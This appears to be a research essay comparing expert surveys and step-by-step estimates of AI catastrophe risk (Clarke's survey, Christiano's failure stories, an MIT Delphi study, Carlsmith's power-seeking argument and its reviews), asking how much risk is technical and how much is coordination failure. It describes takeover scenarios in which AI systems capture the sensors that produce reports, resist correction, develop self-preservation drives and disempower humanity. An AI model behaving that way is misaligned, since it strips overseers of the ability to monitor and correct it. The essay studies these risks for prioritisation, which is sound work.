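Part 2 describes a multipolar catastrophe that happens because training produced systems with the wrong goals, so a reader who equates "multipolar" with "coordination failure" would misclassify it. Coordination still plays a part. Christiano writes that reducing the risk may be expensive without a good technical solution, and that people may not manage a response until a clear warning comes. He also expects the final collapse to begin in a period of vulnerability, and his first example of such a period is a conflict between states. A respondent could have read that as a war, but the War option requires deliberate human action as the immediate cause.

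Part 1 is the hardest to classify. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), Clarke, who also ran the survey, asked why people wouldn't simply stop using the bad measures once they noticed the harm, and listed five mechanisms. Companies and governments that hold back fall behind their competitors. Influential people lobby against restrictions on systems they profit from, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. For a while, it is unclear whether things are getting worse. Society comes to depend on the systems. The systems themselves resist correction.

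Competition and lobbying are coordination problems in the ordinary sense. One of Clarke's examples is a police chief who realises that a crime-prediction algorithm is unfair but can't drop it, because reported crime would probably rise and damage the chief's career. Another chief in the same position would probably do the same. But the chief faces this dilemma only because the example assumes that nobody knows how to build an algorithm that pursues fairness itself.

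Commenters on Clarke's essay emphasised different mechanisms. Vanessa Kosoy saw a tragedy of the commons, in which powerful AI systems benefit whoever deploys them in the short term but destroy everything of human value in the long term. Rohin Shah agreed that the competitive mechanisms mattered but thought the situation would become permanent mainly because of dependence on the systems and their resistance. Two respondents could therefore have given Part 1 the same 18% for different reasons, one citing competition and the other the systems themselves. In the hundred imagined futures, most Part 1 catastrophes would probably fall among the seven that either remedy would have prevented.

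Christiano's later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* makes this even clearer. In it, society handles AI more competently than he expects it to. Regulators punish fraud, companies audit their auditors, and states sign treaties that seem to work. Everything still fails, because people can only train the systems to avoid problems that show up in reports, and the systems eventually take over the sensors and cameras that produce the reports. That looks like a technical failure, but for a long time people could still have shut everything down. They didn't, because a country doing so alone would have become militarily irrelevant. An agreement between the United States and China might have been enough.

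The story also fits the survey's options badly. Most of it resembles Part 1, but it ends with people dead or without any influence, and the Part 1 option covers only a partial loss of influence. It doesn't fit Part 2 either, because its AIs didn't have the kind of hidden goals described there.

The production web has the same problem. Its companies pursue output, an easy-to-measure goal, and human extinction follows. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* presents three versions of the story, which differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up. In the third, countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline. All three end the same way because competitive pressure pushes events in that direction, whoever takes each step. Critch published the stories in March 2021, seven months after the survey, so respondents couldn't have been thinking of them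 by name.

The biggest omission from the list is competition among AIs that obey their owners, which Bensinger's second question also left out. It fits none of the misalignment scenarios and isn't war or misuse in the usual sense, so a respondent who feared it would have had to put it under "other". One could reasonably object that the omission matters little, because the scenario may depend on some misalignment after all. Software that really served a company's shareholders wouldn't use up the air and water they need. But it could still harm people who own no shares.

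### The range for coordination

The means give a rough idea of how much the sorting matters, but they need adjusting because the means for the six options add up to at least 105%. The total is probably too high because people skipped scenarios they hadn't spent an hour thinking about, so each mean comes from a slightly different group. A split that adds up to 100% gives 49% to the three misalignment scenarios, 26% to War and Misuse together, and 25% to "other". War and Misuse had similar means, so War accounts for about half of the 26%.

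| What counts as a coordination failure | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|
| War only | About 13% |
| War and Misuse | 26% |
| War, Misuse and Part 1 | About 44% |
| War, Misuse, Part 1 and everything under "other" | About 69% |
| Every catastrophe that enough coordination would have prevented | Up to 100% |

The last row has no useful upper limit. A treaty that stopped everyone from building highly capable AI would prevent "Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like", so a respondent who thought such a treaty possible could call nearly every catastrophe a coordination failure. Another respondent with the same survey answers could call 87% of catastrophes technical failures, if they thought good enough research would have prevented all of them except wars.

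Adding up the medians can also mislead. Martin does this in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* and reports that War, Misuse and "other" covered around 40% of the probability. But the medians for all six options add up to between 70% and 82.5%, rather than 100%. The median respondent gave 50% to the misalignment scenarios, so the better figure for the rest is about 50%, provided that each person's answers added up to 100%.

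The averages also count every respondent equally, whatever their estimate of the total risk. Suppose one person gives AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and attributes 60% of that to coordination failure, while another gives a 60% chance and attributes 10% of that to coordination failure. The average coordination share is 35%. But coordination failure accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the first person's estimate and 6 of the second's, which together make up about 12% of their combined 62 points. Respondents' estimates range from 0.1% to 100%, so weighting the shares by total risk could change the result a lot. That would require the individual answers, which the published summary leaves out.

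Even if a scenario's share is correct, a funder cannot infer from it how much risk a remedy would remove. Preventing every AI-related war would avert fewer than 13 of every 100 catastrophes if, in some of the futures where a war was prevented, a misaligned AI took over a few years later anyway.

In a 2023 comment on Clarke and colleagues' write-up, Maxime Riche matched each scenario to a field of work that would make it less likely, and calculated that improving cooperation was only about half as important as solving the hard version of alignment. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, because respondents had been very unsure, the scenarios overlapped, and fields of work don't match scenarios one to one. He wrote that certain kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

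Riche replied that uncertain estimates are still worth using when nothing better exists, and that the misalignment scenarios don't overlap much with War and Misuse. Both points are fair, but cooperation can help prevent both wars and AI takeovers, even though the two are usually easy to tell apart. Riche's calculation gave cooperation no credit for preventing takeovers, so its result for cooperation is probably too low, though the survey gives no way to work out by how much.

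### Catastrophes from too little AI

The survey defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided "had humanity's development, deployment or governance of AI been otherwise". Respondents also read three examples: AI causes the catastrophe directly, AI is a risk factor without which it wouldn't have happened, or humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls far short of its potential.

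A reader noticed that the definition seems to include disasters in which AI plays no part. For example, a nuclear war might end civilisation in 2050, before anyone has built human-level AI. If a safe AI would have prevented the war, humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing AI differently. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. Their best guess was that most participants hadn't thought of them. One respondent, however, remembered being unsure whether to count them.

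Another reader objected that the question mixed the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, so someone who learns that experts are worried can't tell whether to shut AI research down or fund more of it. Clarke and his co-authors answered that in both cases humanity could have avoided catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, and that they had wanted to know what respondents thought would go wrong, not what to do about it.

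That is a fair defence of the survey as a study of scenarios, but it still leaves the answers hard to divide by cause. The 2050 war can't go under War, because that option requires that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI. It would have to go under "other", along with, say, a natural pandemic that better AI would have stopped. An unknown part of the 25% may therefore come from people who thought humanity would build AI too slowly, and neither alignment research nor an agreement to slow down would help with that.

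### What respondents meant by "other"

Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments. Clarke and colleagues reported that most of these had never been written up publicly. At least a few were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the true misalignment share is probably somewhat above 49%.

Martin, who had access to all the descriptions, used them in a later report on catastrophes that result from human decisions instead of an AI takeover. (The report dates the survey to 2019.) Martin found several themes: fragile infrastructure that people had automated, gradual erosion of values and institutions, systems that follow their instructions but cause harm nobody anticipated, and bureaucracies running without human oversight. Martin then sorted human-caused catastrophes into four groups:

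- "Decay", in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without any single war or takeover, for example through misinformation, mass unemployment or cheap and powerful weapons.
- "Totalitarianism", in which AI helps one group or ideology gain permanent control.
- "War", much as in the survey.
- "Non-anthropocentric disasters", in which the future looks acceptable but loses a great deal of value, for example because animals go on suffering or mediocre values become permanent.

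Many of these would count as coordination failures. In one of Martin's stories of decay, companies under intense competition rush unreliable AI into medicine, social work and diplomacy, and inconsistent regulation fails to stop them. In another, a hacker group backed by a hostile state attacks a country's financial system, and the damage spreads through AI systems around the world. Common safety rules might have limited the harm in both stories, as might better security research in the second.

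The original options did not clearly cover some of the scenarios people feared, such as totalitarianism. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* lists a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent as an example of misuse, whereas Martin found totalitarian scenarios among the "other" answers. Two respondents who feared a permanent dictatorship may therefore have counted it under different options.

Martin judged war to be the biggest threat of the four because it has a clear route to enormous destruction and wars, unlike AI takeovers, have happened before. Martin thought decay was more likely than war but less often fatal. Martin describes the scores behind these judgements as initial intuition. They are one person's ranking and don't show how respondents divided the 25%.

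*Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a longer list that the survey's lead author published later, includes "value erosion", in which competition increasingly shapes the future and leaves humanity powerless without people ever explicitly losing control to AI. This comes closest to the missing scenario of competing but obedient AIs. The list also includes a "lame" future, in which people use AI to lock in poor values or institutions, and conflict between powerful AI systems that might threaten to cause suffering to get their way. Value erosion and AI conflict would both belong on the coordination side of a new survey, and the 2020 survey had no separate option for either.

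Nobody seems to have run that new survey. As of May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed only two surveys of AI safety and governance experts, this one and Bensinger's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers related ground, but it reports how convincing AI experts found various threat models, and those answers can't be turned into shares of a catastrophe. The 2020 figures therefore remain the only ones of their kind, and the respondents gave them more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

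## Rating competition and misalignment as separate risks

In a rating survey, unlike the 2020 allocation survey, an expert who fears both competition and misalignment can give both a high score. The most detailed recent example is Saeri and colleagues' June 2026 study of 24 AI risks.

It is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The method is meant to remove disagreements that come from misreading a question and to stop well-known participants from swaying everyone else, but the final answers aren't independent guesses. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 finished all three.

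The panel was much broader than the groups of safety researchers whom Bensinger and Clarke surveyed. Members needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk, and some managed AI risk at banks and other large companies. Among those who named a type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine people (4%) worked at a leading AI company.

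### A lower bar for catastrophe

For each risk, MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group behind the study, asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. Experts spread 100 points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm was catastrophic if it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable in one of eight other areas, such as a global loss of privacy or permanent authoritarian rule. If several kinds of harm were possible, experts had to use the most severe level that applied.

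A financial crisis that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count. The original threshold was $10 billion, but trial participants found it too low because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year.

This threshold is far below extinction, so the percentages are hard to compare with those of earlier surveys. Saeri and colleagues point out that estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% in forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", but the experts' one in five also covers purely financial or political outcomes.

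Because of the five-year limit, someone who is sure that misaligned AI will kill everyone in 2040 could honestly give misalignment a very low score.

### What the experts answered

Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the risks most relevant to technical and coordination failure. A dash marks a figure that the paper shows only in charts.

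| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
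| Governance failure | 155 | About 14% | – | 5–10% |
| Multi-agent risks | 109 | – | – | 5–10% |

The 17% for misalignment is the 9% that remained plus the reported fall of 8 points, so rounding could move it a point either way. The study found that, with mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and only five stayed above 10%. Governance failure and multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their ranges are given as 5–10%.

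In a headline result, competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe risks and misalignment did not. The ranking uses average severity on a five-point scale, on which dangerous capabilities, competition, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49. False information made the top five with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, although misalignment's chance was higher. Competition and misalignment had nearly the same chance of catastrophe.

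The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The 68 people who rated competition and the 125 who rated misalignment were therefore different groups, though they may have overlapped. People tend to study what worries them, so the equal scores could mean only that specialists in each risk worry about their own subject to a similar degree. A single group rating both risks might not have scored them equally.

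In one question that avoided this problem, all 272 experts were asked to pick, from the 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. The top choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), power centralisation (24%), disinformation and influence (22%), loss of a shared sense of reality (22%) and dangerous capabilities (22%). Neither competition nor misalignment made the top five. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen whatever was most prominent outside their own field, or that they weighed concerns that the severity scale doesn't capture.

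The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Experts mostly agreed about the middle of the scale but differed sharply over how many points to give to catastrophe. They differed more on risks with no track record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, than on ones like cybercrime, where they could start from past damage. The confidence intervals show only how much an average might change with a different set of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. Domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do.

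### One disaster under four headings

Suppose no law requires safety tests, and a company skips them to launch before a rival. Its new model pursues goals nobody intended, breaks into banks and causes $150 billion in losses. Experts on competition, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and governance failure would each count this disaster under their own risk.

The definitions the experts read make this kind of overlap unavoidable. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design, which may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or other failures. "Misalignment" covers systems that act against human goals, possibly by using dangerous capabilities. "Governance failure" covers rules and oversight that can't keep up with AI, a failure that could contribute to nearly any disaster on the list.

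The list comes from the AI Risk Repository, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists into 24 groups. Saeri and colleagues chose it partly because its designers meant the groups to be mutually exclusive, but they write that dangerous capabilities and weapons "overlap in practice". Both statements are reasonable, because each published risk can be sorted into its best-fitting group even though a future event doesn't have to fit in only one.

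The probabilities therefore can't be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. The first six in the table already sum to about 108%. The study didn't ask for the overall chance, and it warns that the outcomes are probably correlated. The ratings are compatible with very different answers. If the other risks caused catastrophes only in futures where dangerous capabilities did too, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

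Counting only competition and misalignment, the range is roughly 17% to 34%, depending on how often both are involved in the same disaster. Someone choosing between safety research and a treaty would want to know the size of that overlap.

The definition of competition is also a problem. It describes developers or states racing for advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". This makes competition a cause of other failures on the list. A race kills people only if it leads to an unsafe system or a war, and the definition mentions only the unsafe system. It leaves out cases where every system does what its owner wants but competition between the owners causes the harm.

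In the hundred imagined futures, competition in this sense would score 15%, made up of the eight in which a solution was skipped and the seven in which a flawed system was rushed out. All 15 also count towards misalignment's 25%. In real answers, competition wouldn't fall entirely within misalignment, because an error-prone system can do damage without being misaligned, and some experts may have counted wars anyway. But technical research would have prevented seven of those 15, so a high score for competition doesn't mean that such research can't reduce the danger.

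Experts who worried about harmful interaction between AI systems could use another entry, multi-agent risks, which covers conflict, collusion and cascading failures among many AI systems, as well as competitive pressures that favour some kinds of system over others. The production web and bargaining failures between obedient AIs probably fit best there. But the repository lists multi-agent risks with misalignment under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", and lists competition and governance failure under "socioeconomic & environmental harm". A reader who used those headings to separate technical failures from coordination failures would therefore count the production web as a technical failure.

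### Is competition easier to fix?

Moving from business as usual to pragmatic mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by about 10 points, to 7%, and from misalignment by about 8 points, to 9%. That is a reduction of nearly 60% for competition and a little under half for misalignment. The larger reduction for competition may not mean that experts think it is easier to fix, though if they did, that would be a good argument for spending on governance.

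Saeri and colleagues caution against this. They give three possible reasons why some risks fell more than others: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, efforts to reduce them may already be under way, or risks that start higher may have further to fall. They can't tell which reasons apply from their data. They did not ask how effective any particular measure would be, and they leave that to a future study.

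The last of the three reasons doesn't explain why the falls for competition and misalignment differ, since both started at about 17%, but the other two might. However, the difference is only about 2 points, it compares partly different groups of people, and the reported figures are rounded. The interval around competition's starting figure alone is nearly 10 points wide, though the size of each fall is likely to be more certain than that suggests because an expert's two answers are probably correlated. Statistical tests confirmed that the estimates for all 24 risks fell, but none tested whether competition fell by more than misalignment.

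There is also reason to expect experts to estimate a larger fall in risk from competition than from misalignment, however hard they think competition is to fix. They are asked to assume that "organizations & governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". In a race, nobody wants to make such efforts alone, because a developer who does loses ground to the others. Assuming that everybody makes an effort therefore removes much of the competition problem. It does less for misalignment, because researchers might try hard and still not find a method that works. An expert who considers a binding agreement between the United States and China nearly impossible could still give competition a big reduction.

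The size depends on what each expert imagined. The authors kept the description short because they thought a specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose real meaning was unclear even to experts. They accept that experts may have pictured different sets of policies. One might have thought of voluntary safety testing and another of licensing with inspections, which would affect a race very differently.

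Other risks with social or political causes didn't fall as far. Power centralisation, in which AI concentrates wealth and influence in a few hands, went from 18% to 11%, a relative fall of about 40%. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to gain from it. Inequality and unemployment also stayed at 11%. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of this persistence to the structure of markets, which safeguards inside a model can't change. Power centralisation fell by slightly less than misalignment did, which suggests that the experts didn't see governance problems as generally easier than technical ones.

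The experts also rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with each risk, on a scale that combined whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to and whether its behaviour contributes to the harm. Both the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that regulate them received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, so the ratings do little to show whether the experts saw a risk as a job for engineers or for governments.

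MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, concludes that developers' voluntary action won't be enough. It also argues that some risks, such as dangerous capabilities, need international coordination, because a country that banned AI with those capabilities could still be in danger if others had not. That is sensible, but it means that one of the most technical-sounding risks on the list is partly a coordination problem.

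### An earlier survey of impact and likelihood

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, asked for separate scores for likelihood and impact. They worked at the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, and wanted material for scenarios about international security. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as how soon advanced AI arrives, who builds it and how fiercely people compete over it. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, for a total of 47.

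The survey went to university groups working on AI risk, companies including DeepMind and OpenAI, machine learning researchers, and analysts in defence and intelligence. Its organisers also looked for respondents on AI alignment forums and at conferences on existential risk. All the answers came in before ChatGPT was released. There were 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge.

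The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Dimension | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Race dynamics | 86 | 67 |
| Monopolisation | Race dynamics | 71 | 63 |
| Cooperation | Race dynamics | 13 | 37 |
| System failure | Dominant risk | 68 | 74 |
| Misuse | Dominant risk | 71 | 62 |
| Structural risk | Dominant risk | 58 | 61 |
| AI gets the intended goal wrong | Technical safety risks | 70 | 74 |
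| AI seeks influence | Technical safety risks | 84 | 65 |
| AI learns a hidden goal of its own | Technical safety risks | 56 | 57 |

The "dominant risk" dimension is the closest the survey comes to a question about whether the danger is technical. Respondents leaned towards the technical answer, scoring system failure 74 for likelihood and structural risk 61. But they also gave an arms race the second-highest impact score of all 47 conditions, behind a sudden jump in AI ability (88). An arms race is close to a textbook structural risk, since it works through the incentives that states and companies face, but the framework listed it separately under "race dynamics". Respondents who feared competition could express that there, which probably left less for "structural risk" to cover.

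An arms race scored 2 points higher on impact than influence-seeking AI among 42 people, a difference too small to settle which has the greater impact. The likelihood comparison is between different kinds of events. The arms race's score of 67 describes how likely a race is, and a race could happen without causing a disaster. The score therefore doesn't conflict with the Delphi panel's 16.6% estimate of the chance that competition leads to catastrophic harm within five years.

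The likelihood scores aren't probabilities either, although the paper sometimes writes them as percentages. On timing, respondents gave 42 to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 66 to 20–40 years and 43 to over 40 years. These periods don't overlap, so probabilities couldn't total more than 100%, but the scores total 151. Respondents were told to judge every condition independently, and some participants had raised concerns that the conditions weren't mutually exclusive. A likelihood of 74 is best read as "fairly likely compared with the other items".

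Kilian and colleagues then paired up the conditions, averaged their scores and used a clustering program to sort the pairs into four possible futures. The most dangerous, "Emergence", combines an arms race with a sudden jump in AI ability and systems that seek power. This grouping isn't good evidence that experts expect competition and misalignment to occur together, because the program groups pairs with similar scores. Conditions with very high impact scores will tend to end up in the same group whether or not anyone thinks one leads to the other.

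Survey respondents gave a likelihood of 66 to a multipolar scenario, in which advanced AI spreads among several powerful actors, and 38 to a single group or system holding it. They rated the impact at 56 for several actors and 75 for one. They expected a world in which coordination would matter, but considered a world where one project gets far ahead more dangerous.

### Tool or agent?

Ratings of misalignment also depend on whether a respondent believes AI systems can have goals. One Delphi expert wrote that AI tools can't create their own goals yet, and didn't expect companies to release any that could. Others on the panel thought the necessary kinds of deception were already well demonstrated.

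*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a 2025 survey on this disagreement. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of them were academics and 16% worked in industry. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They gave the answers below before reading a short passage on AI that Field provided, so the answers show what they already believed.

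| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
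| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The last three columns are average ratings. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so that column probably averages the ratings of seven people.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and to want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. This second group also knew more about AI safety. Most respondents knew little about the subject, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals,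 such as staying switched on.

Calling these two distinct world views may go too far. The evidence is correlations between people's answers to different statements, and Field counted correlations as low as 0.25. People spread evenly along a line from "tool" to "agent" would produce the same pattern as two separate camps. It is also unclear whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or worried people learn about it.

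Half of these experts accepted the basic premise of the misaligned-agent threat model, that AIs will develop drives of their own, but the survey doesn't compare this threat with threats from competition. None of its nine statements mentions rival companies, states or war. An expert who sees AI as a tool might still expect people to cause a catastrophe with it, but could have agreed only with the general statements about catastrophic risk.

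The groups differed least over whether self-preservation drives will emerge, where safety researchers scored only about a third of a point higher than the others. They differed by around one and a half points over whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. People might fail to turn off such an AI for two reasons. A misaligned system might resist, which would be a technical failure. Or, as in Christiano's later story, the switch might work but competition might keep anyone from using it. A respondent who expected the second case could have agreed with the statement because people would have been able to turn the AI off, or disagreed because they would not have done so.

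## Estimates built up step by step

The surveys covered so far asked people to judge a whole catastrophe, or a whole type of risk, at once. Another method is to list, in order, all the steps that must happen for the catastrophe to occur, and to give each step a probability assuming all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence. If a company has a 50% chance of building a dangerous system, and a 20% chance of releasing it once built, the chance of a release is 50% × 20% = 10%. Some steps concern engineering and others concern people's decisions, so the method looks like a promising way to separate technical failure from coordination failure.

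The 5% estimate that Bensinger objected to in 2021 came from a calculation of this kind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) described six steps by which AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do. The table calls such a system an advanced agent.

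| Step | Claim, assuming the earlier steps | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
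| High-impact failures | Deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result highly unstable. Low-end guesses at every step gave a total of about 1%, high-end guesses gave about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the steps. Faster AI progress alone probably doesn't explain the change, because even setting the timelines step to 100% would raise the product only to 7.9%. He repeated the estimate of more than 10%, this time for his own lifetime, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*,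 written for an Oxford University Press volume.

### Which steps are technical?

Alignment difficulty is the only step mainly about engineering. The timelines step is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and the catastrophe step is largely a moral judgement. The other three depend on what people do. Carlsmith assigned 65% to the high-impact failures step, partly because he was pessimistic about international coordination. He expected less responsible developers to use risky systems and others to follow for fear of being left behind. The disempowerment step depends on whether governments and companies contain the damage once they have seen it.

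The steps don't divide cleanly into technical and coordination failure, though. A dangerous system counts towards alignment difficulty only if it looks attractive to deploy, and that depends on customers, regulators and rivals as well as engineers. Carlsmith's reasons for the alignment difficulty step include competition that pushes developers to release systems they know may be unsafe. When he tried a shorter version of the argument without the incentives step, he lowered alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives fewer dangerous systems would seem worth deploying.

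Disempowerment is partly a technical problem. Carlsmith thought failures could continue even as society watched them get worse, especially if nobody had found an alignment method that kept working as AI improved and didn't put careful developers at a disadvantage. A response would probably have to make alignment easier, weaken the incentives to take risks, or reduce the number of people able to take them.

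### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside experts to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published most of these reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and added two more, by Eli Lifland and Ben Levinstein, in 2022 and 2023. The last row gives medians from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment.

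| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
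| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three steps together | – | – | Over 77% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Under 0.001% |
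| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Reviewers disagreed most about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. On alignment difficulty, the most technical step, answers ranged from 0.1% to 95%. On disempowerment, which is about whether people can correct their mistakes, they ranged from well under 1% to 95%. Much of this spread comes from David Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist. Among the nine other reviewers who gave separate figures, the highest answer is about five times the lowest on each of these two steps, and about nine times the lowest on timelines and on high-impact failures. Their answers on incentives were much closer, from 50% to 90%.

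Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same answers as Carlsmith on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but his total estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected advanced agents to arrive later and thought people would correct failures more easily. He also gave only even odds that losing power to such systems would be an existential catastrophe, since their values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. A survey that asked both men only for a total would have suggested a large disagreement about the danger of AI without showing that they agreed about the engineering.

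People can also reach the same estimate for different reasons. David Wallace and the software engineer both ended up at 2%. The engineer thought alignment would probably be hard (80%) but expected warnings and market pressure to prevent expensive failures, which the engineer gave a 10% chance. Wallace gave alignment only a 30% chance of being hard, but thought that if it was, failures would almost certainly follow (95%). His estimate was low mostly because he doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070.

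That doubt is harder to justify now. In September 2026 Paul Christiano wrote that the full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away. A reader who now thinks advanced agents are certain to arrive can set that step to 100% and keep the others, which gives about 17% for Wallace, 2.5% for the engineer and 7.9% for Carlsmith. These updates are rough, since an early arrival might also leave less time to solve alignment, which would change the later steps. Readers can't update an estimate this way if it was given only as a total.

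The superforecasters' estimates best illustrate what the method can reveal. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that they thought alignment was more likely to be difficult than Carlsmith did (58% against 40%). Their overall risk estimate was still only a fifth of his original figure, because they expected people to prevent very expensive failures or, failing that, to stop them from spreading. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards their estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was reluctant to defer on the catastrophe step, which he considered mostly a philosophical question.

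### A product has no unique split

Carlsmith's 5.1% can't be divided into technical and non-technical shares, because it is the product of six probabilities. If research halved alignment difficulty from 40% to 20%, the total would fall to 2.6%. It would also fall to 2.6% if inspections and liability laws halved the chance of high-impact failures from 65% to 32.5%. Halving any of the six numbers has the same effect, whatever its starting value. Doing both would bring the total down to 1.3%, so two remedies that each remove half the risk on their own would together remove three-quarters of it.

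Preventing any one of the six steps removes all the risk. By that measure, alignment difficulty accounts for 100% of the 5.1%, as does each of the other five steps, for a total of 600%. In the hundred imagined futures, more research would have prevented 17 of the 30 catastrophes and more coordination 20, so at least 7 could have been prevented by either. In a chain of necessary steps the overlap is complete, because preventing any step prevents every catastrophe the chain describes.

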